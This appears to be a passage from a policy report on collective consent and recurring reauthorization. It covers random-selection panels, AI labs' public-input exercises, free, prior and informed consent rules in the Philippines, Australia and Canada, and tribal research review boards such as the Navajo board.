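Members of a panel drawn by lot don't have to campaign, and they have time to hear evidence. The consent assemblies described earlier would work this way, as would Frazier's council of 100 Americans. But a random draw can miss small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the probability that a random panel of 100 contains none of its members is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a group that makes up 0.1%, it is about 90%. A panel of 1,000 would almost certainly include someone from the larger group, but it could not deliberate in one room.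 Reserving seats solves the problem only for groups that the organisers have thought of. Choosing a new panel at each renewal would bring fresh judgement, but its members would not have heard what the developer promised the previous panel. If only half the members were replaced each time, some of the panel would have heard those promises.

Membership organisations, such as unions and patients' associations, are best at keeping track of past promises. They have staff who can read a technical report, and they can bargain between votes. But they speak only for those who joined, and their leaders may prefer a settlement that brings the organisation money or standing. Some tribal nations avoid this problem by having their own boards review research, so the reviewers answer to a government that tribal members already elect.

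The best way to represent affected people depends on the decision. A council or a local vote is the natural choice for a data centre, and a union for the conditions of data work. For the release of a dangerous model, the most defensible option is probably for a government to decide after consulting a panel chosen by lot, since only a government can enforce a refusal.

### Accepting a grave risk for other people

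A patient may accept the risk of a dangerous operation for themselves, but not for another patient. When a majority approves a dangerous project, it also accepts the risk for those who voted no. Strict consent would require unanimity, which would let any one person block a project that might save thousands of others. A majority vote is therefore closer to authorisation, and the dispute is over how much danger a majority may authorise.

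Goodin favours supermajorities for large decisions and for the protection of entrenched minorities. In a renewal vote, the effect of a supermajority rule depends on how the organisers word the question. If continuing requires two-thirds, just over a third of voters can stop the project, but if stopping requires two-thirds, the project continues even when 60% want it to end. A rule meant to protect a minority from harm should therefore require the supermajority for continuing. This increases the risk of hold-up, because fewer people have to combine to demand payment. A separate vote by the most exposed group protects that group more precisely but carries the same risk.

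Some harms should not be put to a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reach this conclusion from their own principle, because a person's physical safety is so much that person's own concern that a majority with little at stake should not be able to trade it away. A gate can therefore set a maximum level of risk that no approval can exceed.

Weighting votes by stake makes little difference for catastrophic risks. If an accident could kill anyone, everyone's stake is roughly equal, and voters disagree mainly about how likely the accident is and who will benefit from the project. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing wrong with people voting according to conflicting beliefs if those beliefs are reasonably informed. But equal stakes imply equal votes across borders too, so a panel of Americans, however carefully drawn, could not accept such a risk on behalf of Kenyans.

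### What the labs have tried

Several labs have asked the public how their models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything the training method could not put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report crimes.

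The scoring required more than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the result a kind of rule by the majority. Software sorted participants into two clusters by how they voted. A statement's score was the share of the larger cluster that agreed multiplied by the share of the smaller one, and the cut-off was 0.723. If 95% of the larger cluster and 60% of the smaller one agreed, the statement scored 0.57 and failed, although about 83% of all participants supported it. Even 85% support in both clusters fell just short. The rule protected groups with minority opinions, which are not necessarily the minorities at risk. The survey company could not balance the sample by race, and the organisers had screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

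The surviving statements became a "public" constitution that shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own but put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well in language and mathematics. Public input had changed the model, but the model was an experiment, and nobody had asked the participants whether Anthropic should build or release one.

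*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, 2026) describes what Anthropic did after the 2023 exercise. In 2025 the company had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. But a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and the model itself. Anthropic had not bound itself to the 2023 exercise and did not repeat it for the new text.

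OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme of 2023 paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of gathering public views. The teams used online votes, chat-room deliberation, focus groups and interviews. Suresh and colleagues observe that many such projects left open how anyone should use the findings, and Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. In August 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It amended parts of the document where the two differed, but decided for itself which changes to accept.

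Meta has come closest to repeating a deliberative exercise. In 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together almost 6,500 people from 32 countries for small online discussions of bullying in virtual reality. Meta held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants, on questions such as how long a chatbot should keep users' data. Landemore regards them as pilots that measured sentiment, and wants Meta to replace them with a permanent institution.

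*Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) ranks forms of public involvement in four tiers. In the tier that best fits these exercises, a private company gathers feedback, and the public's influence depends on how much of it the company adopts. The paper calls instead for local AI councils and for data that communities own and manage together.

Suresh and colleagues argue that public input into a general-purpose model has a "participatory ceiling", because companies have little reason to share control and questions about such a broad model are too abstract for people to use what they know. A teacher can judge a tutoring tool in a particular classroom but can only guess at what would happen if a model valued respect above clarity. Suresh and colleagues would therefore move most participation to the level of a field, such as medicine or journalism, and then to each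 specific use. For a tool that transcribes medical appointments, patients' organisations could pool recordings of different dialects and set tests for the tool, and each clinic's staff and patients could then decide whether to adopt it.

Recurring reauthorization suits a clinic well because a clinic has a list of its patients and staff and can hold another vote after a year of use. A clinic's vote does not address the risks that arise in the lab. If the clinic rejects a transcription tool, it protects its own patients, but the lab can still train and release the underlying model.

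## Free, prior and informed consent: asking again at each phase

Indigenous peoples have long experience of deciding collectively whether an outside project may go ahead. Many have a recognised territory and their own decision-making procedures, so no one has to define a new electorate. Governments disagree about whether free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) obliges them to accept a refusal, and about whether one decision is enough for the whole project.

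### What international law requires

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. It calls on states to consult Indigenous peoples in order to obtain their consent before approving any project that affects their lands. It is stricter about relocating a people or storing hazardous materials on their land, which a state may not do without their consent. The Declaration is not a treaty, so it does not bind states by itself.

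Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a 1989 treaty, binds the roughly two dozen states that have ratified it, including Peru and Colombia. It requires governments to consult with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. A government that consults properly but fails to get agreement can usually still go ahead.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights set a higher standard in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007). Suriname had granted logging and mining concessions on the territory of the Saramaka, whose ancestors had escaped slavery. The court ruled that for large projects with a major impact on the territory, the state must obtain the Saramaka's consent according to their customs. For smaller projects, the state must consult them, assess the impact and share the benefits. An official therefore has to classify a project before the community knows whether it can refuse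 the project.

Governments often insist that FPIC is not a veto. Canada's government takes this view of its 2021 law on implementing the Declaration. In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN Special Rapporteur on Indigenous peoples' rights, rejected a general veto but argued that a significant direct impact creates a strong presumption against proceeding without consent, and that in some cases the presumption becomes a prohibition. The Legal Rights Center, a Philippine advocacy group, argues in its briefing *On the Draft 2026 Rules and Procedure* that the right to say no must be "absolute, final, and binding". If a state can override a refusal, the community can stop a company from proceeding on its own, but the state only has to consult the community.

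In a 2018 study cited by Human Rights Watch, the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, reviewed how courts and UN bodies had interpreted FPIC. It concluded that consultation should start while a project is still being conceived and designed, not "when crucial details have already been decided". At that stage a community can still change the design, but it cannot yet know much about the effects. The obvious solution is to ask again at each phase, as the community learns more about them.

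### The Philippine procedure of 2012

The Philippines has one of the most detailed consent procedures. Its Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997 forbids government agencies from issuing or renewing a licence that affects an ancestral domain (the territory a people has traditionally held) without that people's certified consent. The National Commission on Indigenous Peoples (NCIP) set out the steps in *The Revised Guidelines on Free and Prior Informed Consent* (2012).

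The company first submits a profile of the project, including its size, pace, duration, risks and reversibility. A team of commission staff and two Indigenous elders or leaders then investigates on the ground, normally within ten working days. They map the affected area and identify whose consent the company needs. If they find that the project affects no ancestral domain, the company can skip the remaining steps, but it must promise to seek consent if an overlap emerges later.

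For mines, dams and other large projects, the community then holds two assemblies on its own land. At the first, members check the investigators' findings, confirm who their elders are, settle how they will decide, and may choose independent experts. At the second, the company presents the project's costs, benefits and likely harms, the experts respond, and anyone may ask questions.

The community then begins deliberating at least ten days after the second assembly and has up to two months to reach a decision through its own customs. Commission staff may record the proceedings, but the company may not take part or interfere.

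If the community says yes, it negotiates a written agreement with the company, and commission staff explain the agreement at another assembly in a language the community speaks. Members can confirm it before their representatives sign. The agreement must cover benefits, monitoring at the company's expense, penalties, how long it lasts and how to renegotiate the financial terms. The company then posts a bond to pay for damage or broken promises. If the company does nothing for a year after getting its permit, the commission can cancel the certificate of consent, which discourages companies from collecting approvals for later use.

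Section 20 requires the community to decide separately on each major phase, such as exploration, operation and the hiring of an operator, unless the agreement specifically provides otherwise. That exception is a weakness, because a company negotiating over exploration has a strong incentive to seek consent for later phases too. For mining, another section largely fixes this by requiring each agreement to provide for a new consent process after exploration. The agreement must also state whether a merger, takeover or transfer of rights requires a new decision, so the community can negotiate which of these changes require one.

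The Philippine Supreme Court has applied similar reasoning to renewals. According to the Legal Rights Center, the court held in a 2022 case about the mining company Lepanto that renewing a mining agreement is a new grant, not the continuation of an old right. Lepanto therefore needed fresh consent, even though its agreement predated the 1997 Act. This is very close to recurring reauthorization, although the center notes that such agreements can run for 25 to 50 years, so some of the people who approved a mine will die before the vote on its renewal.

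### The 2026 revision

On 1 May 2026 the commission announced that it had approved new rules. According to Human Rights Watch, communities affected by large projects must hold an assembly within 10 days of being notified, and they then have 30 days to build consensus. For small projects the limits are 4 days and 7 days. Indigenous groups and members of Congress had to ask the commission to make the text public.

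In a statement reported by Gregorio in *NCIP defends revised rules on securing IP consent*, the commission's chair, Nancy Catamco, defended the rules as the result of more than a decade of review and consultation, meant to fix problems with the 2012 version. The rules create a public server for project documents, tighten conflict-of-interest provisions, and require companies to disclose more and to keep complying with FPIC throughout a project.

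Amnesty International Philippines replied that the commission had "railroaded" the consultation and set fixed deadlines for decisions that communities cannot rush. It also objected that the commission can only investigate, monitor and recommend action when a company breaks the rules. Enforcement stays with the agency that approved the project, which may not want to admit a mistake.

Under the draft that the commission circulated in April 2026, a certificate of consent remains valid only if the company meets its obligations. This continuing duty is useful, but it does not give the community a continuing right to decide. A company that kept every promise could satisfy it even if the community had come to regret the project.

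The table compares the 2012 rules with the April draft, which the Legal Rights Center published with its briefing. The approved text may differ, though the deadlines that Human Rights Watch reports match the draft's.

| Question | 2012 rules | April 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on mineral exploration? | The community, through its own customs | Elders and leaders whose standing officials have validated |
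| How long do they have? | Up to two months | Seven working days |
| How long for a large mine? | Up to two months | 30 working days |
| How long to negotiate the agreement? | No fixed limit | Ten working days for a large mine, two for exploration |
| Does each phase need its own consent? | Yes, unless the agreement provides otherwise | One process may cover several phases of an integrated project |
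| What if an agency extends a permit unchanged? | No exemption from the full process | A visit to inform the community and confirm that nobody objects |
| What if the company renews a permit? | Full process | New consent, but normally no new field investigation |

The change to exploration is far greater than the new limit of 30 working days, though the limit has drawn much of the criticism. The decision on exploration moves from the whole community to its elders, who have less than two weeks to make it. Exploration is also the phase at which a refusal saves both sides the most money. The 30-day limit gives communities about six weeks, compared with a previous maximum of two months. A people whose customs require deliberation over a whole season would have missed either deadline.

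The draft weakens consent at each phase without abolishing it. Under the 2012 rules, a single consent covers several phases only if the community accepts this in the agreement. Under the draft, a company can seek one consent for all phases of an integrated project, though an official may require separate processes if the phases differ substantially. But exploration and mining still need different government permits, and the draft ties each certificate of consent to a permit and cancels the certificate when the permit ends. A company that applied for the two permits in turn would probably still have to ask twice. The community would no longer be guaranteed a second decision, and a regional official would have more say over whether it got one.

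Under the draft, a renewal always requires new consent, but an extension that leaves the project unchanged requires only the visit described in the table. Residents who say nothing would count as agreeing to the extension. The Legal Rights Center fears that companies could use a series of extensions to continue indefinitely. Even a renewal would normally rely on the original field investigation, although people who were children then may now be adults with a claim to take part.

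The draft would also approve an application automatically if the commission failed to rule on it within 30 working days. The application must already include an agreement signed by the community, so the Legal Rights Center overstates the problem when it calls this "consent by bureaucratic default". But the public would lose a check on how the company obtained the signatures. That loss is serious because the company itself would write the report on the consent process, and a complaint of coercion would not automatically pause the deadline.

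Opposition continued through the year, and in August leaders from 19 tribes held a day of rituals to protest the new FPIC guidelines, according to the Legal Rights Center's *Indigenous rituals waged to deter new FPIC Guidelines* (2026). In *Indigenous groups wary of weakened protections in new FPIC guidelines*, Bustamante (2026) reports that Indigenous leaders and lawyers expect the guidelines to weaken the right to reject projects. In *Will the new FPIC guidelines fast-track the Pax Silica hub*, Eco (2026) asks whether they will speed up a technology hub planned on ancestral land. Meanwhile, the UN issued guidance that sets a higher standard for governments seeking Indigenous consent, according to Conde's *UN raises standard for IP consent* (2026).

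### The Northern Territory's single decision

Australia's Parliament went further in the Northern Territory in 1987, when it removed traditional owners' conditional right to refuse a mine after agreeing to exploration. That second veto already had limits besides the exception for mines that matched approved plans. The 1976 Act exempted the Ranger uranium project and part of Groote Eylandt from the consent rule. Owners could refuse a mine they did not want, but if a council refused because a company would not accept its terms, such as a higher price, the minister could appoint an arbitrator to set new ones. Once the company accepted those terms, the council had to consent.

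Neither the 1976 Act nor the 1987 Act explains why the Australian Parliament merged the two decisions. Mining companies had complained that they could pay for years of exploration and then be refused the mine, which is the hold-up problem. Parliament added several clauses in 1987 that address this complaint. In an exploration agreement, a council may charge for damage and disturbance, but not for the value of the minerals or for giving its consent. If the minister cancels a company's licence, a rival that wants to take over within five years must repay what the first company spent on exploration, which compensates the developer without charging the community.

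Part of the second veto passed to the federal minister. When a company submits its mining plans, the minister must check them against the methods it described before exploring. The minister must block the mine if the plans depart from that description, their impact is so great that the council would not have agreed to exploration, and the national interest does not require the mine. This is a trigger, but an official decides instead of the owners. It also gives companies a reason to describe their methods broadly, so that their later plans are less likely to depart from the description.

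Mining and exploration continue on Aboriginal land despite the right to refuse exploration. According to the Northern Land Council's *Mining Exploration and Production*, companies are exploring, or negotiating to explore, about 30% of it. Mining on Aboriginal-owned land produces more than 80% of the value of the Territory's minerals, over $1 billion a year. These figures do not show that removing the second veto increased exploration, because they include no comparison with the years before 1987. The manganese mine on Groote Eylandt, one of the Territory's largest, is older than both Acts.

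The merger made the first decision harder, and the Environmental Defenders Office calls it "onerous". The earlier calculation about a second vote suggests that owners who would have allowed exploration to learn more now have a reason to refuse it.

### Asking again after a refusal

In the Territory, consent to exploration commits the owners to any mine that follows, but a refusal lasts only five years. The 1987 Act then gives the refused company 30 days to reapply before its rivals may. In the Philippines, the 2012 rules bar similar proposals for six months after a refusal. A company can ask the community to reconsider within 15 days if it offers something new to meet the objections. The elders may reject the request without calling another assembly.

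If a yes is permanent and a no is temporary, a company can win by persistence. Suppose that each request has a 20% chance of success, and that the outcome of one does not affect the next. The chance of at least one yes in five requests is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

A community that is four times as likely to refuse as to agree each time it is asked has an 89% chance of saying yes at least once in ten requests, so it will probably end up with the project.

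The assumption that each request is independent makes persistence look somewhat more effective than it is. Some communities will never agree, and each refusal makes it more likely that the company is dealing with one of them. Suppose that half of all communities always refuse, and the other half agree 40% of the time. The chance of success on a first request is still 20%, but the chance of at least one yes in five is:

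0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 0.46

Repeated requests can wear people down. Elders and families spend weeks in meetings for each one, while the company pays staff to attend. Opponents may move away or die, and a company can offer more money each time. In those cases, the community becomes more likely to say yes with each request.

The length of the bar determines how quickly a company can succeed by asking repeatedly. Five requests require four waiting periods, which total two years with a six-month bar and 20 years with a five-year bar. A long bar can also hurt a community that changes its mind, perhaps because a company has found a cleaner method. The 1987 Act addresses this by letting the Land Council itself seek an earlier application after two years. The minister must be satisfied that the original refusal was not an attempt to get more money, that the reasons for it no longer apply, and that a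 new application is in the public interest. Letting the community reopen a refusal sooner than the company can is a sensible rule for any gate.

Requiring renewal further reduces the advantage a company gains by asking repeatedly. If the community in the first example also had to renew its consent, and the chance of a yes was still 20%, the project would have about a 13% chance (0.67 × 0.2) of winning approval within five requests and then surviving its first renewal. Renewal has this effect only if the project stops when the community refuses and the company cannot ask again the next month.

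### Refusals and pressure in practice

National totals of refusals are scarce, so most evidence comes from individual cases. The cases below show what makes a refusal stay in force, but not how often communities refuse, because disputes attract more attention than quiet agreements.

In 2013 India's Supreme Court ordered village votes on a plan to mine bauxite, an aluminium ore, in the Niyamgiri hills of Odisha. The Dongria Kondh, who live there, regard the hills as sacred. The state government chose 12 villages out of more than a hundred, which critics saw as an attempt to limit the opposition. All 12 assemblies rejected the mine, and the national government refused permission in early 2014. The mining company, Vedanta, had already built a refinery nearby but said it would not mine without local consent. In 2016 a state-owned company asked the Supreme Court to allow new votes. The villagers'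 refusal held because the court had ordered the original votes and would not let the losing side call new ones.

Peru shows how little a community can achieve without a right to refuse. Its 2011 law on prior consultation, which puts ILO Convention 169 into effect, leaves the final decision to the state. In 2015 the government closed a consultation over Lot 192, a large oil concession in the Amazon, after reaching agreement with some Indigenous organisations while others still objected. *Unfulfilled promises of the consultation approach* (Flemmer and Schilling-Vacaflor, 2016) examined oil, gas and mining consultations in Peru and Bolivia and found that Indigenous groups had little influence over the results. A government that can choose which organisation's agreement counts benefits from divisions within a community.

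A right to refuse is not enough if the company controls the meeting. In the Legal Rights Center's account of the Kaliwa Dam, a project to supply water to Manila, the organisers held the assembly and vote at a resort outside the ancestral domain, although the 2012 rules required assemblies to take place inside it. Elders said that they felt unsafe so far from home and that the organisers had threatened to withhold their return fare unless they voted for the dam. People signed attendance sheets to claim their expenses, and the sheets later served as evidence of consent. The government's water agency has maintained that the communities agreed to the project.

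Kaliwa is a case of manufactured consent, in which the paperwork records an agreement that the community did not freely give. The 2012 rules already prohibited much of what the elders described, so better wording alone would not have prevented it. The April 2026 draft prohibits bribery, threats and secret negotiations, but also makes the applicant arrange and pay for venues and transport. An independent body could pay those costs from a fee charged to the company. Pressure can also come from outside the consent process, since people living with soldiers nearby may not feel free to refuse. *A law for the Lumad at 29* (Guanzon, 2026) reports that Indigenous communities still complain of displacement, encroachment on their land and militarization.

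The Mirarr people of the Northern Territory tried to withdraw consent to a uranium mine at Jabiluka, on their land. The Northern Land Council had agreed to the mine in 1982. Yvonne Margarula, who later became the senior traditional owner, argued that the company and government had worn down the previous generation until it gave in. The Mirarr had no legal way to withdraw, and construction began in 1998 despite their opposition. After a long blockade and an international campaign, the mining company stopped work and filled in the tunnel. In 2005 it signed an agreement not to develop the mine without Mirarr consent, and in 2024 the Territory government declined to renew the lease. The agreement gave the Mirarr a veto that they had lacked under the law, but winning it took more than 20 years and a campaign that few communities could repeat.

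### Staged consent for Canada's nuclear waste

Canada's nuclear industry has tried to obtain consent before spending most of the money. In 2013 Ontario Power Generation, a publicly owned electricity company, promised not to build a storage site near Lake Huron for the less radioactive kinds of nuclear waste without the support of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation. A federal review panel recommended approving the project in 2015. In January 2020 the nation's members voted against it by 1,058 to 170, and the company abandoned the site even though regulators might have let it build.

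The Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which Canada's nuclear power companies fund, is planning a separate underground store for used reactor fuel. It spent more than a decade narrowing a list of 22 interested communities and said it would build only where the hosts were willing. In November 2024 members of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, in north-western Ontario, voted to let the process continue in their area. The organisation chose the site ten days after the nation announced the result.

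The nation's members had agreed only to the next phase, in which engineers and scientists study the rock, water and other conditions in detail. Its leaders stressed that the vote did not approve the store. The nation will also assess the project under its own laws, alongside the federal regulators. In effect, it allowed the investigation without promising to accept what might follow, and so kept the right to a second decision that traditional owners in the Northern Territory lost.

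This arrangement suits a project that develops slowly, since the store is not expected to take any fuel before the 2040s. The nation will know far more at its next decision than it did in 2024, and a refusal would still keep out all waste. The decision before the first delivery matters more than any later renewal, because once the store holds used fuel, a refusal could stop further deliveries, but removing what is already underground would be difficult and expensive.

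Who counts as a host is still unsettled. Eagle Lake First Nation, a neighbouring community, went to court after the site was chosen, arguing that the site is also in its territory and that the organisation had wrongly excluded it. Even a careful series of votes can leave out people with a claim to decide, and organisers can correct this in the next phase only if they are willing to reconsider who votes.

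## Community bodies that review research

A community that controls land can refuse a mine by keeping the company out, but researchers usually want blood samples, medical records or volunteers for an experimental drug. Some communities have set up permanent bodies to decide who gets access to these and what happens to the samples and records afterwards. The strongest of these bodies make several decisions on the same study, so they are among the closest existing models for recurring reauthorization.

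### Sharing control of a study

Community-based participatory research (CBPR) has two main origins. In the 1940s the psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed "action research", in which people study a problem in their own setting, act on it and study the result. In the 1970s the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, the Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda and others argued that poor communities should produce knowledge about their own lives instead of supplying it to outsiders.

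In 1998 the public health researcher Barbara Israel and three colleagues set out eight principles for community-based research. Researchers should treat the community as a unit with its own identity, build on its existing strengths, and work with it as a partner in every phase. The partners should learn from one another, pay attention to social inequality, and turn findings into action that benefits them all. They should work in repeated cycles, take a broad view of health that includes social conditions, and share the results with everyone involved.

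In much of the work published as community-based participatory research, residents do little more than help to find participants, and the researchers decide almost everything else. *Community‐Based Participatory Research*, a 2004 evidence review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, examined 60 studies. Communities helped to recruit or retain participants in 50 of them, but helped to set priorities in only 28 and to develop the funding proposal in 14. Researchers often applied for grants before they involved the community, so they had already promised a funder what they would study.

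The eight principles also do not specify who prevails if the partners disagree, so a community needs a further rule before it can refuse.

### Blood samples from the Havasupai

The Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, approved a study once and then lost track of it. In 1989 members asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was increasing among them, according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*. Martin brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* reports that in May 1990 the tribal council authorised research on a genetic link to diabetes. Over the next four years the researchers took blood from tribe members. Published accounts of the number of donors range from about 230 to 400, and they disagree on whether all the donors gave written consent. The stated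 purpose on the consent form was to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders".

The researchers found no genetic link and dropped the diabetes work in 1991 without telling the tribe. They and others then used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. Mental illness carried a heavy stigma among the Havasupai, and the migration research contradicted their belief that their people originated in the canyon. The tribe learned of these studies only in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, who had given blood, attended a student's dissertation presentation.

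The tribe sued in 2004. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* notes that the university's IRB had approved research on both diabetes and schizophrenia. In April 2010 the university's governing board settled the case, paying $700,000 to 41 tribal members and returning the remaining samples, so no court decided whether the donors' consent covered the later studies.

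The researchers had three permissions with different limits. The council had approved diabetes research, the university's IRB had added schizophrenia, and the consent form covered almost any disorder. None clearly covered migration, which is not a disorder. If the council's approval had lasted only a year, the researchers would have had to return in 1991 and report that the diabetes work had failed. The tribe could then have asked for its blood back before most of the other studies took place.

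Individual consent alone would not have solved the problem. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* (2011) explains that US regulators did not apply human-subjects rules to samples that nobody could link to a named person. But a finding about inbreeding among the Havasupai affects every Havasupai, including those who never gave blood. In 2018 the governing board adopted a policy on consulting tribes. According to *Partnership for Native American Cancer Prevention*, tribes may approve or reject every part of a study under their jurisdiction, and this authority covers data without names.

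### The Navajo Nation's twelve phases

The Navajo Nation, whose reservation covers parts of Arizona, New Mexico and Utah, has had its own Human Research Review Board since 1996. The board's *Procedural Guidelines for Principal Investigators* divide each study into twelve phases, which the table groups by purpose.

| Phases | What the researcher must do |
|---|---|
| 1–2: Local support | Obtain resolutions from the local governments, called chapters, or the schools and health boards where the study will take place, and a letter from a tribal programme |
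| 3–4: Application | Submit a complete file, present the study for ten minutes and answer questions. The board then deliberates in private |
| 5: Data collection | Obtain a permit that lasts one year, report every quarter and ask the board to approve any change |
| 6–8: Findings | Present early results, discuss them with the tribal programme, and obtain approval for a final report |
| 9 and 12: Data | Hand the data to a Navajo programme and then to the nation's data centre |
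| 10: Publication | Submit any manuscript to a vote, which needs five approvals besides the chair's |
| 11: Feedback | Present the results to everyone who supported the study at the start |

The fifth phase is a recurring review. A researcher who needs more than a year must request a continuation 60 days before the permit expires and be present when the board decides. Any change to the study also triggers a review. The permit expires unless the board renews it, so the board does not have to prove that anything has gone wrong to end a study.

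The board keeps some control after the fieldwork ends. *Beverage Consumption Patterns Among Navajo Children Aged 2–5 Years* states that the study's data belong to the Navajo Nation and that anyone else who wants to use them needs the board's approval. Under this rule, a project like the Havasupai migration research would have required a new request.

The vote on publication is harder to defend. It allows a community to correct mistakes and stop a paper that would stigmatise its members. But officials could also use it to suppress evidence that a clinic they run is treating patients badly. *Navigating University Openness in Research Policy Inconsistent with Indigenous Data Sovereignty* describes a similar rule on another reservation, where the tribal government may block any publication it considers potentially harmful. That rule conflicted with the university's policy that its researchers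 must be free to publish.

The board's legal power is also weaker outside the reservation. Spicer (2026) reports in *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* that in the United States it is unclear who should approve research on Native people who live off reservations. The 36 people at the workshop saw solidarity as a reason for tribes to review such research wherever it takes place. Contracts can make up for part of this weakness. Tribal health professionals interviewed for *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples* described binding agreements on who owns data and specimens and who reviews publications. Such a contract still binds researchers after they leave the reservation, but it does not bind a company that never signed one.

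### The Navajo moratorium on genetic research

The Navajo Nation has stopped all genetic research. According to the Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Health, Education and Human Services* (2024), a bill introduced that November, a council committee told the review board in August 2001 to prohibit genetic studies until the nation had a policy on them. A formal moratorium followed in 2002, to last until the council amended its research code. The moratorium was not a response to the Havasupai case, because the Havasupai did not discover what had happened to their blood until 2003.

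By 2017, the Navajo Nation's ban on genetic research seemed close to ending. Navajo Times' *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research* described near-consensus among the leaders, researchers and medicine men at a workshop. A working group began drafting a policy in 2018. But *Survey* (Sevigny, 2021) reports that a survey of nearly 700 Navajos found widespread uncertainty about lifting the ban, and that most respondents had not known it existed.

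The pandemic interrupted the working group's work, and the 2024 bill proposed re-establishing the group until the council lifted the moratorium. The group was still reviewing drafts in March 2026, so the moratorium appears to remain in force after 24 years. The Navajo Nation Council's *Proposed Agenda of the Genetics Policy Development Working Group* (2026) lists seats for a medicine person and three community representatives but leaves them blank.

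The Navajo Nation meant its pause to last until it wrote a policy, but the pause has become close to permanent because it has no end date. The Navajo may well prefer this to a ban that expired before they were ready. Still, a review every few years would have required the council to decide whether to keep the pause, so a reauthorization process should set a date for reconsidering refusals as well as approvals.

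### Kahnawake and boards that only advise

Kahnawake, a Mohawk community of nearly 8,000 people near Montreal, handles disagreements over publication differently. *Understanding community-based participatory research through a social movement framework* traces its diabetes prevention project to a study by two local doctors, who found type 2 diabetes in 12% of residents aged 45 to 64, twice the rate in the general population. A volunteer community advisory board reviews all the project's research for approval. The community set up the board because ethics committees at nearby universities rarely included anyone from Kahnawake and knew little about its culture, according to *(Epistemic) Injustice and Resistance in Canadian Research Ethics Governance*.

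Residents and researchers also wrote a code of research ethics, which sets out each partner's duties from design to publication. No partner can veto a publication under the code. A partner who disagrees with an interpretation may add their own, and the others must not publish without it unless that partner causes undue delay. This protects the community from being misrepresented without letting anyone suppress a result. It gives less protection if the mere existence of a finding would cause harm, as the Havasupai believed of the schizophrenia research.

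Most community advisory boards in clinical trials have much less power. These boards spread through AIDS research after US funders began to require them at trial sites around 1990. Members comment on consent forms, suggest how to recruit people and warn researchers about rumours. The sponsor, the IRB and the national regulator decide whether the trial goes ahead. This is consultation as this report uses the term, even though the members meet regularly for years.

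### Who spoke for the sex workers of Phnom Penh

In 2004 researchers from California and New South Wales planned to test whether tenofovir, a drug already used to treat HIV, could prevent infection. They wanted to give 960 sex workers in Phnom Penh either tenofovir or a placebo every day for a year. *The Trials of Tenofovir* (Hammer and Lundstrom, 2005) reports that the Women's Network for Unity, a sex workers' union with about 5,000 members, asked for at least 30 years of insurance against side effects, access to the drug if it worked, fuller information and direct negotiations. The union also feared that women in the trial would feel protected and stop using condoms.

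A US official objected that decades of care would be an "undue inducement", meaning a benefit so large that people would ignore the risks. Hammer and Lundstrom reply that international guidelines already entitled participants to free treatment for injuries caused by a study, and that the union was asking for nothing more. They compare the insurance to a product warranty. A seller who is sure of a product can afford to guarantee it, so a refusal makes buyers suspicious. The comparison is persuasive, although it could be hard to prove decades later that the drug had caused someone's kidney disease.

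In August 2004 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, cancelled the tenofovir trial before anyone had taken a pill. The following February, Cameroon's government suspended a similar trial that had enrolled 400 people, according to *Media reporting of tenofovir trials in Cambodia and Cameroon*. Activists had alleged that the investigators deliberately let participants become infected. *The Abandoned Trials of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV* (Singh and Mills, 2005) reports that an official inquiry dismissed rumours that staff had injected people with HIV. The inquiry asked for more regular reports and accreditation of a clinic, and recommended letting the trial resume once the sponsors had fixed certain administrative problems. A third trial, in Nigeria, closed in March 2005 because its sponsor decided that the team could not meet laboratory and operational standards.

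The researchers believed foreigners had engineered the opposition. Cha, in *Prostitutes succeed in halting Aids drug trials in Cambodia*, found some support for this, since outside activists had organised most of a later rally by email. But the union's leaders had raised their own concerns from the start and called their movement grassroots. A member of Act Up-Paris, the AIDS group that advised them, said he had wanted better benefits for the women and had never intended to stop the trial.

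In *We Must Not Let Protestors Derail Trials of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV*, Lange (2005) argued that the investigators had consulted community groups intensively, but that no organisation had a mandate to speak for them all, so researchers could reach an agreement with one group and face a protest from another the next day. Lange thought a tiny minority had blocked research that people in Phnom Penh needed far more than people in Paris did. In *The Tenofovir Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Trial in Thailand*, Chua, Ford and colleagues (2005) replied that the Thai organisations objecting to another tenofovir trial did represent drug users, and that the trial's investigators had rebuffed them until a very late stage.

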